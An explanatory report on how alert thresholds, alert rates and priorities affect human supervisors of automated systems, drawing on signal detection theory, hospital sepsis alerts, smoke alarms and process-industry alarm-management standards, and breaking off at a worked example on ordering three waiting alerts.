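# Alert Frequency, Thresholds and Priorities for Human Supervisors of Automated Systems

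## How alert settings work and what a supervisor does with alerts

Automated systems now do much work that once needed constant human attention, such as driving taxis, running chemical plants, monitoring hospital patients and looking for intruders on computer networks. Many still depend on a person for cases they cannot handle. An alert is any signal such a system uses to get a human's attention or decision. The supervisor is the person, on site or remote, who monitors the systems and responds to their alerts, often for many vehicles, machines or patients at once.

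Three main settings control how alerts work. The alert threshold is the level of evidence at which the system issues an alert, so a low threshold makes the system sensitive. The alert rate is the number of alerts that one supervisor receives in a given time. Priority determines which waiting alert the supervisor sees or handles first. Designers and researchers disagree about how to choose all three. The choice matters most in degraded conditions, when equipment, sensors or surroundings are worse than normal. These conditions often affect many units at once, and the supervisor then has the least time for each alert.

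A home smoke alarm is a simple example of all three. Its threshold is the amount of smoke that makes it sound. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, give the example of a cook making a stir-fry, who might want a higher threshold. The alert rate is how often the alarm sounds in a given period, such as a month. It depends on the threshold, what the household cooks and where the alarm hangs. In *New Smoke Alarms Are Better at Detecting Fires*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends placing the alarm at least 6 feet, and ideally 20 feet, from the cooking area. Priority matters when one device detects two dangers. In a combined smoke and carbon monoxide alarm made by Kidde, the smoke alarm takes precedence when both are present.

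### Signal detection

Cooking can set off a smoke alarm because, as NIST engineer Amy Mensch put it, "cooking is almost a fire". A smoking pan and a small fire can produce much the same sensor reading. Signal detection theory, a mathematical model of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, starts from this overlap. It places every case that a system monitors along a line according to the strength of the evidence for trouble. Harmless cases, called noise, form one bell curve. Real events, called signals, form another farther up the line, and the two curves partly overlap. The threshold is a point on the line, and the system issues an alert for every case beyond it.

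Each case has one of four outcomes. A real event is a hit, or true alert, if it crosses the threshold and a miss if it doesn't. A harmless case is a false alarm if it crosses the threshold and a correct rejection if it doesn't.

Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. It expresses how well the system tells real events from harmless ones, whatever its threshold. If both curves have the same width and the threshold is a number of standard deviations above the center of the noise curve, then

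hit rate = 1 − Φ(threshold − d′)

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(threshold)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The hit rate is a share of the real events, and the false-alarm rate is a share of the harmless cases.

Botzer and colleagues point out that discrimination usually depends on the technology and users can do little to improve it, whereas a manufacturer or user can easily move the threshold. But moving the threshold only reduces misses by increasing false alarms, or the reverse. At the extreme, a system that flags everything never misses. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how people and automated checkers catch errors, uses this extreme case to explain why its model holds the false-alarm rate fixed.

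A detection rate quoted alone is therefore weak evidence of quality. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) argue this in *Beyond detection rate* about people who watch for rare targets, and the argument also applies to machines. Detection can fall because discrimination has worsened or because the threshold has risen. Only false alarms distinguish these causes, because they increase when discrimination worsens and decrease when the threshold rises.

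The latest US manufacturing standard for smoke alarms, in force since 2024, is meant to improve discrimination. It requires alarms to respond to more kinds of fire and also to stay silent while two hamburger patties broil 10 feet away. None of the 45 older alarms that NIST tested in 2016 could meet the standard. In NIST's kitchen laboratory, the new alarms sounded during cooking about as often as the old ones. If the new alarms do catch more fires, as meeting the standard implies, then discrimination has improved, because lowering the threshold alone would also have caused more false alarms.

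### A worked example

Suppose a system with a d′ of 2 monitors 1,000 cases in an eight-hour shift, and 10 of the cases are real events. With the threshold at 1.0, about 84% of the real events and 16% of the harmless cases exceed it. The supervisor receives about 8 true alerts and 157 false alarms, or about one alert every three minutes. With the threshold at 1.8, the shares fall to 58% and 3.6%, and the supervisor receives about 6 true alerts and 36 false alarms, or about one alert every twelve minutes.

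The lower threshold thus detects between two and three more real events, with about 46 extra false alarms for each one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of error is and how common real events are.

Some designers start with an acceptable alert rate and set the threshold to match. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a method of warning about hazards that cameras cannot see. The method takes a given limit on the false alarms a person can tolerate and uses the threshold that detects the most hazards within that limit. It expresses the limit as false alarms per hour so that an interface designer can choose it in familiar units. The number of missed hazards then depends on the limit and the quality of the sensors.

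### What an alert is worth

Supervisors do not see hit rates and false-alarm rates. They see alerts and silences, and they need to know how far to believe each. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are true. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of silences during which nothing is in fact wrong. Both depend on the base rate, which is the share of all monitored cases in which a real event is present:

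PPV = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

NPV = ((1 − false-alarm rate) × (1 − base rate)) ÷ ((1 − false-alarm rate) × (1 − base rate) + (1 − hit rate) × base rate)

In the worked example, the base rate is 1%, so 10 of the 1,000 cases are real events. The PPV is about 5% at a threshold of 1.0 and 14% at 1.8, and the NPV is above 99.5% at both. The PPV is low, even though the system separates its two curves by two standard deviations, because the 990 harmless cases create far more chances for a false alarm than the 10 real events create for a hit. If half of the cases were real events, the same system at a threshold of 1.8 would have a PPV of 94%. Its NPV would drop to 70%, because many more of the cases without an alert would be real events.

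Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, point out that as real events become rarer, the predictive value of an alert (PPV) falls and that of silence (NPV) rises. They also assume that supervisors can learn the PPV and NPV more or less accurately from experience, but not the hit and false-alarm rates behind them. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba applied the same arithmetic to cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Because collisions are so rare, most warnings will be false even if the system has a high detection rate and gives a warning in few harmless situations.

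Hospital data support this. Hundreds of US hospitals use a model from the software company Epic Systems to score every patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening complication of infection) every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the model's second version across 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, close to the 58% in the worked example, the PPV ranged from 13% to 26% and the NPV from 97% to 99%.

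Two of the sites show how the base rate affects the share of alerts that are correct. The model raised a false alarm in about 4% of visits without sepsis at MetroHealth in Cleveland, and in about 12% at Oregon Health & Science University. Yet only 20% of the Cleveland alerts were correct, compared with 26% in Oregon, because sepsis was present in only 1.8% of Cleveland visits, compared with 6.4% in Oregon. A given threshold also caught different shares of cases at different sites. To catch 60% of cases, the threshold had to be 14 out of 100 at one site and 37 at another.

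In the same study, Wong and colleagues simulated reducing the alert rate without changing the threshold, by silencing further alerts about a patient for eight hours after each alert. This cut the number of alerts substantially, but the PPV stayed low. Such a rule can spare nurses repeated interruptions without making the alerts more believable.

### Compliance and reliance

A supervisor can trust a system in two ways. Compliance is acting on its alerts, and reliance is taking no precaution while it is silent. A nurse who goes to the bedside at every alert is complying, and one who skips a routine check because the monitor is quiet is relying. Joachim Meyer suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), after an experiment on warnings in a simulated production task, and developed it into a general analysis in *Conceptual issues in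 the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004).

Of the two forms of trust, compliance should depend on the PPV, since the supervisor wants to know whether an alert is true, and reliance should depend on the NPV. Because a single threshold affects both, a designer who moves it cannot easily strengthen one form of trust without weakening the other. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, explain that designers usually set the threshold low to guard against misses, so supervisors can safely rely on the silences but comply less because so many alerts are false. Rational supervisors would behave this way, but experiments with real supervisors give less clear-cut results, and false alarms may damage both kinds of trust.

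### Acting, ignoring, cross-checking and postponing

When an alert arrives, the supervisor can act on it, ignore it, cross-check it against other information or postpone it.

If acting and ignoring are the only options, the choice comes down to the PPV and the stakes. Botzer and colleagues set out the comparison: the supervisor should act when the expected value of acting exceeds that of doing nothing. Let G be what a response gains when the event is real, and C what a response wastes when it is not. Acting then pays if

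PPV > C ÷ (C + G)

If the benefit of a timely response to a real event (G) is ten times the loss from a needless response (C), the supervisor should act whenever the PPV exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. In the worked example, the supervisor should act on every alert at a threshold of 1.8, where the PPV is 14%, and ignore every alert at a threshold of 1.0, where it is 5%. The lower threshold catches more events, but its alerts would be useless to this supervisor. If G is thirty times C, the limit falls to about 3%, and the supervisor should respond to alerts at both thresholds.

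Supervisors often ignore alerts. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's sepsis alerts in 2023. The article attributes this to alert fatigue (responding more slowly or less carefully after many alerts) and the burden on staff as much as to the model. The 13% figure may overstate how often staff ignored alerts, since a nurse can attend to a patient without acknowledging the alert on a screen.

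A person can also ignore all future alerts by switching the device off. In the *SCOA Use and Functionality in U.S. Households Survey* (2024), commissioned by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, 8% of households with smoke alarms believed that at least one was not working. Of these, 27% had disabled alarms on purpose. That is about 2% of all households with smoke alarms, and they get no benefit from a well-chosen threshold on an alarm they have disabled.

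Cross-checking an alert against other information makes a supervisor more certain whether it is true. A remote operator can look at a vehicle's cameras, and a nurse can look at the patient. Some alerts cannot be checked, such as the in-flight icing alert cited by Manzey and colleagues, which a pilot has no means of verifying. Cross-checking also takes time from other work. Manzey and colleagues expect people to act at once on alerts that seem almost certainly true, ignore those that seem almost certainly false, and do the more laborious check only when they are in doubt. Supervisors have limited time even for these checks. At two minutes each, checking all of the 41 or so alerts at a threshold of 1.8 would take about 80 minutes of the shift, and checking all 165 alerts at a threshold of 1.0 would take five and a half hours.

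Supervisors in control rooms and cockpits postpone alerts by finishing their current task first. Wickens and Colcombe think people who have met many false alarms will probably still check the next alert, but later, rather than ignore it. A low threshold therefore still leads to interruptions after a supervisor has come to doubt the alerts. Postponing a true alert can do great harm if the event gets worse with time, whereas postponing a false alarm does none. Postponed alerts also pile up, and priority then matters because the supervisor must choose which to handle first.

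### Two ways for conditions to degrade

The example so far has assumed a normal shift. Conditions can degrade in two different ways, each of which roughly doubles the number of alerts when the threshold stays at 1.8.

Real events may become more common, for example when a storm, an outage or an epidemic raises their number from 10 to 100 in 1,000 cases. The system works as before. Alternatively, harmless cases may begin to look more like trouble, for example because rain or dirt affects the sensors. The number of real events stays at 10, but the noise curve shifts 0.5 standard deviations toward the signal curve, so d′ falls from 2 to 1.5. The table gives the results, with each figure rounded separately.

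| Conditions | Threshold | True alerts | False alarms | All alerts | Misses | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, sensitive setting | 1.0 | 8 | 157 | 165 | 2 | 5% | 99.8% |
| Normal | 1.8 | 6 | 36 | 41 | 4 | 14% | 99.6% |
| More real events | 1.8 | 58 | 32 | 90 | 42 | 64% | 95.4% |
| More noise | 1.8 | 6 | 96 | 102 | 4 | 6% | 99.5% |

The two bad shifts look much alike to the supervisor, because in both an alert comes about every five minutes instead of every twelve. But 64% of the alerts are true in the shift with more real events, and only 6% are true in the shift with more noise. A supervisor with the 9% limit worked out above should therefore act on every alert in the first shift and on none in the second.

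The silent cases differ just as much, though the screen doesn't show it. With more real events, 42 of them go undetected, or about one in every 22 silent cases. With more noise, about one in 200 silent cases is a missed event, which is hardly worse than normal. During a surge of real events, the supervisor therefore needs to pay more attention to the quiet units just when the alerting ones take up all of it.

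Raising the threshold is the obvious way to reduce a flood of alerts, but how many more real events the system then misses depends on what caused the surge. In the noisy shift, moving the threshold from 1.8 to 2.3 cuts the alerts from about 102 to 39, and the system misses two more events. In the shift with more real events, the same change cuts the alerts from about 90 to 48, and the system misses 20 more. Even in the noisy shift, performance does not return to normal, because the false-alarm rate falls to its old level but the system catches only about 4 of the 10 real events, down from 6. Similarly, in the model in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, if an automated checker becomes less precise and the false-alarm rate is not allowed to rise, the whole loss appears as misses.

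Hospitals faced this ambiguity in the spring of 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the first version of the Epic sepsis model, at an unchanged threshold, around the arrival of COVID-19. Between three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first case, the number of patients fell by 35%, the daily number of alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker and more of the alerts may have been true. The model may also have been less accurate for patients with the new disease, because it was built on earlier patients. The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show whether one or both explanations are right. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses said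 there were too many, without knowing why they had increased.

The cause is easier to identify when researchers know the outcomes. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports on a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019, with the threshold kept at a 10% risk. Per 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model produced 7 more false alarms and 1 more miss than in the earlier years. Skinner and Giesbrecht's work suggests that worse discrimination would increase both kinds of error, and no change of threshold could do that.

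A supervisor in the middle of a surge has no such records but can cross-check a few alerts. In the worked example, suppose the supervisor picks five at random. The chance that all five are false is below 1% if the surge comes from more real events and about 75% if it comes from more noise. Ten minutes of checking would therefore usually show which is the cause, provided that the alerts are independent. Five alerts from vehicles on the same dark street would provide little more evidence than one.

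## Sensitive alerts or few alerts: the two opposing cases

The best threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and people who design and regulate alerts disagree about this. Railway engineers and makers of hospital monitors have generally favored sensitive alerts, accepting many false alarms to miss almost nothing. Since the 1990s, engineers in the chemical, oil and power industries have moved toward having few enough alerts for a supervisor to deal properly with each one.

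### The case for sensitive alerts

A missed gas leak or cardiac arrest can kill, whereas checking a false alarm may take a minute. In the worked example, the sensitive setting produced about 46 extra false alarms for each extra real event detected. At a minute each, checking them would take about three-quarters of an hour, which is well worth it if the event could have killed someone.

Signal detection theory gives the threshold that follows from such a comparison. G is again the gain from responding to a real event, and C the loss from a needless response. If the supervisor responds to every alert, the best threshold is the point on the evidence line where

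height of signal curve ÷ height of noise curve = ((1 − base rate) ÷ base rate) × (C ÷ G)

In the worked example, where d′ is 2 and the base rate is 1%, the best threshold is about 2.1 if G is ten times C. If G is a hundred times C, the best threshold is almost exactly 1.0, which is the sensitive setting.

Sensitive alerts also encourage supervisors to rely on them, which leaves supervisors free for other work. Wickens and Colcombe concluded from two experiments with student pilots that a threshold producing four false alarms for every miss was justified, partly because the pilots flew more accurately with it.

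Many dangers build up gradually, so a low threshold gives the supervisor more time to respond. AIOH's *Gas Detectors and Their Place in Occupational Hygiene* (2026), a guide from the Australian professional body for workplace health specialists, describes two thresholds on personal gas detectors. The lower one gives early warning so that workers investigate, ventilate the area or change what they are doing. The higher one calls for immediate action, often stopping work. A false alarm at the lower threshold does little harm because the response takes little effort.

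Hospital monitors have some evidence in their favor too. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* reports that several alerts preceded each of 17 "Code Blue" emergencies (calls for immediate resuscitation) in intensive care units. The researchers could not count how many events the monitors missed overall, but they were confident that the monitors had missed no lethal ones.

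Railways have made the preference for sensitivity an engineering rule. In the United States, *Control circuits* (1996), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires safety-critical circuits in level-crossing warning systems to be fail-safe, so that a fault leaves the system in a safe state. The Code also requires circuits that affect train safety to follow the "closed circuit principle". *Principle, closed circuit* (1968) defines this as a design in which current normally flows through the circuit and any interruption puts the equipment in its most restrictive condition. A broken wire therefore has the same effect as a danger signal. According to Intertech Rail's *Fail-Safe Rail Systems & Standards*, a signal that loses power turns red, and a failed track circuit (which detects trains) is treated as a train on the line.

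These faults produce false alarms by design. Intertech Rail's *How Do Fail-Safe Relays Prevent Train Accidents?* defends this choice on the grounds that "railways would rather accept nuisance delays than tolerate unsafe proceed conditions." The company sells the relays it recommends, but the federal rules apply the same principle.

Fear of lawsuits also pushes designers toward sensitive alerts. *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value* attributes the high sensitivity of hospital alerts to a desire for high performance and concern about liability. A miss can leave an injured patient and a record showing that the device gave no alert. The harm from false alarms is spread over thousands of shifts, so it is much harder to trace to one manufacturer's decision.

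### What the cost comparison leaves out

The formula gives every false alarm the same weight, however many there are. If G is a thousand times C, the best threshold in the worked example falls to about −0.16, and the supervisor receives about 10 true alerts and 556 false alarms in an eight-hour shift. Checking them all at a minute each would take almost nine and a half hours. Some alerts would go unanswered, and the assumption of equal weight would no longer hold.

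Intensive care units have reached similar numbers. *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise* reports that Barbara Drew and her team collected every monitor alert from 77 beds at a San Francisco hospital for a month. There were more than 2.5 million, or roughly 1,000 per bed per day. The team checked about 12,000 alerts of six heart-rhythm types and found that between 3.3% and 68.7% were correct, depending on the type. The same monitors gave warning of all 17 emergencies.

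Supervisors may also respond less reliably after many false alarms, and even a modest decline can cancel the benefit of more sensitive alerts. According to Chemical Engineering Progress (2017), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, process-safety analysts typically assume that a supervisor fails to respond correctly to one alert in ten when the required action is simple, well documented and clearly indicated. With a poor alert system, the failure rate can approach one in two.

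If these two rates applied to the worked example, the supervisor would receive 5.8 true alerts at a threshold of 1.8 and act on 5.2 of them. At a threshold of 1.0, the supervisor would receive 8.4 but act on only 4.2. The sensitive setting does better only if the supervisor acts on more than about 62% of its true alerts. The example is only an illustration, since Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, notes that analysts often use the one-in-ten figure without any real justification.

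Fiona Macrae, a manager at the detector maker Crowcon, told HSM, a workplace safety magazine, that setting gas detectors as low as possible seems safest, but that a history of spurious alerts has led people to ignore detectors or switch them off. Swansea University (2024) tells its staff to set gas alerts low enough to keep people safe and high enough to prevent false alarms, but no setting can do both if the sensor cannot fully separate dangerous conditions from harmless ones.

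Supporters of sensitive alerts can reply that the loss of response may be small. Wickens and Colcombe found only a minor delay in their pilots' responses. But 70% of the alerts in their more sensitive system were true, and they advised caution in applying the result to systems where the PPV is well below 50%, as in much of intensive care.

The railway argument for fail-safe design makes a strong case for sensitive automatic stops but a weaker one for sensitive alerts. When a track circuit fails, the signal turns red without anyone deciding whether to believe the fault, and a stopped train is usually safe. An alert has no effect until the supervisor acts on it. The argument is also weaker without a safe state to fall back on, which a patient in intensive care or an aircraft in flight may not have.

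### The case for few alerts

In the process industries, which include refineries, chemical works and power stations, an alert should require a response. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), states that every alert should be useful and relevant to the supervisor, have a defined response, and come early enough for the supervisor to carry it out. Normally, a message that a pump has started needs no response and belongs in a log.

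This argument is partly separate from the one about sensitivity. If a supervisor can do nothing useful about an event, G is zero and an alert wastes attention, however serious the event is. A plant can remove such alerts without detecting fewer of the problems its supervisors could have fixed.

Three documents set out the approach. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published its guide, Publication 191, in 1999. According to Atkinson, the guide grew largely out of research for HSE on chemical and power plants, which Bransby and Jenkinson also reported in *Alarming performance* (1998). HSE was then dealing with the aftermath of the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, where supervisors had faced a barrage of alerts for five hours. The International Society of Automation (ISA) published a standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009 and revised it in 2016.

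The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adapted the ISA standard for international use in 2014 as IEC 62682. The current edition is *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). EEMUA's guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024), is now in its fourth edition.

Atkinson describes these documents as effectively mandatory in high-hazard industries because regulators treat them as good practice. HSE endorsed the EEMUA guide in its foreword and told plants that inspectors may look for evidence that they apply it or something equally effective. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lists the European version of IEC 62682 as relevant good practice.

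### Rationalization step by step

Alarm rationalization is a review in which a plant decides whether each alert should exist and how to set it. The plant first writes down its rules for what deserves an alert in a document called an "alarm philosophy". *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the IChemE Safety Centre, part of the Institution of Chemical Engineers, recommends a facilitator and a team of experts from several disciplines. The team then goes through the alerts one by one.

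A high-level alert on a storage tank shows what the team has to decide. Hollifield's *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates* describes a tank with three inlet pipes and three outlet pipes. The numbers below are illustrative.

1. **Cause.** The team lists what could make the level rise. There may be too much flow in one or more of the inlet pipes, too little in one or more of the outlet pipes, or some of both.
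2. **Consequence.** If nobody responds, the tank overflows. The team would delete an alert whose neglect had no consequence.
3. **Required action.** The supervisor must find the pipe at fault and correct its flow. Without a useful action, the message should go in a log or on a status display.
4. **Time available.** At the fastest likely rate, the level rises by 1 percentage point a minute. The supervisor needs ten minutes to find the cause and correct it, and the level takes another five minutes to stop rising.
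5. **Setting.** The alert must therefore come at least 15 minutes before the tank is full, at a level of 85% or lower.

The team also assigns a priority, records its reasons and has the rejected alerts removed. If the level often reaches 88% in normal operation, a setting of 85% would cause frequent false alarms, and any higher setting would leave too little time for the supervisor to respond. The plant would then need a larger tank, a slower inflow or an automatic shutoff.

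Raising the threshold has a different effect here than in the signal detection example. A level that keeps rising will cross any threshold below 100%, so a higher threshold leaves the supervisor less time to respond and causes a miss only when too little time remains. Similarly, *Correlating data from different sensors* says that higher thresholds would produce fewer alerts, but later in a patient's decline.

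Plants report large improvements after rationalization. Reising and Montgomery (2005) collected data from companies in an industry consortium for *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*. At one site, two older units with little or no rationalization had up to seven times the alert rate of two newer, fully rationalized units, even though the newer units shut down completely during the study. Equipment age may explain some of the difference.

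After rationalization, another site's average alert rate fell by about a third, even though the number of alerts configured in its control system rose by nearly 20%. The number of configured alerts is a poor guide to how often a supervisor hears one. The companies volunteered these cases as success stories, so they do not show what a typical plant would gain.

Deciding which alerts are useful is also difficult because supervisors disagree. Atkinson had 13 qualified supervisors go through the same 90-minute scenario on a plant simulator and rate 28 alerts using the EEMUA guide's questionnaire, which has five categories ranging from an alert that required action to a nuisance. Their agreement was 0.175 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement among six supervisors in a second scenario was 0.196. One supervisor's opinion is therefore weak grounds for deleting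 an alert, and a team needs to agree on the consequence and the required action.

### Repeating and standing alerts

A few badly configured alerts can cause much of a high alert rate. A chattering alarm switches on and off repeatedly within a short time, and a fleeting alarm comes and goes quickly without repeating. Hollifield, a consultant whose company sells alarm-management services, reports that chattering alarms accounted for 52% of all alerts across 15 projects at power plants. In another example, two alerts together went off about 48,000 times in 30 days, or slightly more than once a minute.

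Engineers can usually stop the chatter with a deadband or a delay. Suppose waves in the tank make the reading swing between 84.5% and 85.5%. Each rise above the 85% threshold produces a new alert. A deadband of 2 percentage points keeps the alert active until the reading falls below 83%, so the supervisor receives only one.

With an on-delay, the system issues an alert only after the reading has stayed above the threshold for a set time, such as ten seconds. An off-delay keeps the alert active until the reading has stayed normal for a set time. A deadband or an off-delay does not delay the first alert, but an on-delay delays every true alert. Ten seconds hardly matters for a slowly filling tank, but it may matter for a patient who has stopped breathing. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue* notes that the studies recommending such delays in hospitals had not measured their effect on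 patients.

A standing alarm, such as one for a pump that is out for repair, stays active as long as its condition lasts. Engineers call it stale after about 24 hours. It adds little to the alarm rate, but a list full of stale alarms makes new ones harder to notice.

These faults return unless someone keeps looking for them. One site in Reising and Montgomery's study had been rationalizing its alerts for ten years and still had high alert rates. After it began to monitor the rates routinely and correct the worst alerts, its average rate fell by about 75% in six months.

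### Shelving and suppression

Supervisors and engineers can also hide alerts temporarily. Shelving lets a supervisor remove a nuisance alert from the list for a limited time, and then the system restores it. Suppression by design uses automatic rules to hide alerts. For example, when a pump is off on purpose, the control system can hide the low-flow alert from its pipe. When part of a plant shuts down, the system can hide the dozens of alerts that always follow and leave those that the supervisor needs.

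Suppression of this kind can reduce false alarms without raising any thresholds, because it uses information about what the plant is doing. In signal detection terms, it improves discrimination. But it can also hide a real event. If a faulty sensor shows a running pump as off, the supervisor will not receive the low-flow alert when the pipe blocks. A supervisor may also shelve an alert and go home without telling the next shift.

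The standards are meant to control both risks. The EEMUA guide gives an example of a hazard study for suppression, in which engineers review the plant's operating modes and each alert they intend to hide. IEC 62682 sets requirements for shelving alerts and keeping shelving records, and has sections on reviewing alerts at shift changes and on unauthorized suppression.

Such safeguards work best when engineers have foreseen the condition and the system can recognize it. They offer less protection in degraded conditions, because the rules depend on sensors that may be faulty. A supervisor who sees a short list of alerts then cannot easily tell whether the plant has few problems or the system has hidden too many alerts.

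Hospitals have often reduced alerts with less evidence that doing so is safe. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* notes that many have made alerts inaudible or widened the range of readings that count as normal. Widening the range makes a monitor less sensitive to changes in the patient, and the paper cites a lack of follow-up data on whether this is safe.

### The rate benchmarks and their evidence

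An alarm flood is a period in which alerts arrive faster than a supervisor can manage. By the usual definition, it begins when more than ten alerts arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five do. The gap between the two limits works like a deadband, so a rate that hovers around ten counts as one flood instead of many. The table gives the main benchmarks for one supervisor's console, which the IChemE Safety Centre compiled from the EEMUA, ISA and IEC documents.

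| Measure | Target | Suboptimal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alerts per ten minutes | About 1 | About 2 | More than 2 |
| Most alerts in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | 20 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in flood | Below 1% | Up to 2.5% | Above 2.5% |
| Stale alerts | Fewer than 5 (ISA, IEC) or 10 (EEMUA) | Up to 20 | More than 20 |

In the worked example, a threshold of 1.8 gives about 0.9 alerts per ten minutes, which meets the target for the average. The sensitive setting of 1.0 gives 3.4, which is poor. Both degraded shifts produce about 2, but most of the alerts are true in one shift and very few are true in the other, so the alert rate measures the supervisor's workload but not whether the alerts are worth answering.

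The target of one alert per ten minutes is based mainly on a judgment of how long a supervisor needs to respond. The IChemE Safety Centre explains that assessing a problem, correcting it and seeing the process recover takes about ten minutes on average. Hollifield points out that the time varies greatly: restarting a stopped pump is quick, but in an hour a supervisor might manage only a few high-level alerts like the one on the tank.

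The limit of ten alerts in ten minutes has more direct evidence, most of which came after EEMUA first published the number. Reising and Montgomery describe a 2004 analysis of video recordings of supervisors handling simulated emergencies. The researchers estimated that responding to an alert took about 49 seconds on average. Earlier workload research suggested that people should be busy for at most 80% of the available time, so supervisors need about one minute per alert, which allows ten alerts in ten minutes.

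Experiments at Louisiana State University then tested different alert rates directly. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, by David Strobhar and Craig Harvey, describes two of them. In the first, students handled alerts on a simulated pipeline for ten minutes at a time. More than 30 students took part, according to Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*. They responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alerts per ten minutes, but significantly more slowly at 20. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2015) reports the same pattern and recommends no more than one alert a minute.

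In the second experiment, 25 professional pipeline and refinery operators worked for an hour at each alert rate (Buddaraju, Harvey and Knapp, 2011, *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*). They took about 19 seconds per alert when 15 alerts arrived every ten minutes, and almost 26 seconds when 30 did. At that rate, the highest tested, an alert arrived every 20 seconds, so a queue formed.

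Strobhar and Harvey conclude that the EEMUA and ISA limits are conservative. That is fair for people who only handle alerts, as the participants did, but real supervisors also adjust the process, talk to field staff and keep records. The experiments therefore support ten alerts in ten minutes as a cautious limit for short periods, but provide little evidence about the right average for a whole shift.

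Real supervisors may stop responding at rates not far above the target. A briefing note from HPOG, a human-factors group in the oil and gas industry, describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. Supervisors there routinely ignored alerts, which came 300 to 400 times a day, or only two to three times per ten minutes. The professionals in the experiment would have had plenty of time at that rate. The difference may be how many of the alerts mattered.

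### Averages and floods

A good average alert rate can hide dangerous peaks. Hollifield gives the example of a week that averaged 138 alerts a day, or 0.96 per ten minutes, which meets the target. But the week included floods of 118 alerts in 40 minutes and 134 in 30 minutes. If a supervisor can handle ten alerts in ten minutes, the two floods exceeded that capacity by 182 alerts. They took up only 0.7% of the week, so the plant would also have met the target for time in flood. Only the limit on alerts in the worst ten minutes would have revealed the problem.

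The professional bodies accept this objection, which is why their benchmarks include peak alert rates. The IChemE Safety Centre states that supervisors hardly need alerts when a plant is stable, and that most alert systems fail during an upset, when they would be most useful. Plants have made much more progress on average rates than on peak rates. Of the 37 consoles that Reising and Montgomery studied, about a third averaged less than one alert per ten minutes, and about a quarter averaged between one and two. All but two exceeded 20 alerts in ten minutes at least once, and 24 exceeded 100. The two that never exceeded 20 may have had no serious upsets during the study.

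The companies tended to submit data from their better consoles, so typical plants were probably worse. The study is now two decades old, but Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues (2014) still described alarm floods as a significant problem despite the industry's efforts.

Rationalization and deadbands reduce alerts mainly during normal operation. In a major upset, many alerts can be true at once and each can have a proper response, so the remaining way to reduce them is automatic suppression. Reising and Montgomery recommend more suppression, but this makes the danger of hiding a real event greatest when supervisors most need help. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* also warns that plants struggle to cut alerts while keeping supervisors aware of what is happening.

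HSE's investigators were more cautious after the Milford Haven explosion. They recommended, among other things, limiting alerts to the number that a supervisor can effectively monitor, and not letting the ultimate safety of a plant depend on a supervisor's response to an alert (quoted in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*). Under the second recommendation, a tank that could overflow would need an automatic shutoff as well as an alert at 85%.

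## The case for ranking and grading alerts

Some engineers and psychologists think the order of alerts matters more than their number, especially in a major upset, when neither a better threshold nor a careful review can shorten the list enough for one person to handle. A supervisor who has time for only four of twenty alerts can still prevent most of the harm by handling the four most important ones.

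Skilled supervisors already choose which alerts to use. Stanton and colleagues' *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* cites a 1972 study in which seven alerts appeared together. The skilled operator never seemed to use more than four of them and often used only one, following the most likely explanation and checking selected readings. Designers who rank or grade alerts try to do part of this selection in advance.

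### Three alerts and one supervisor

Suppose three alerts are waiting. The costs are in arbitrary units, and the supervisor can work on only one alert at a time.

| Alert | Cost if missed | Response due in | Response takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| B | 40 | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| C | 10 | 10 minutes | 1 minute |

A supervisor who handles the most severe alert first works on A until minute 4 and misses B, which was due at minute 2. C is still done on time, so the only loss is the 40 from B. A supervisor who handles the alert with the earliest deadline first finishes B at minute 1, A at minute 5 and C at minute 6, and loses nothing.

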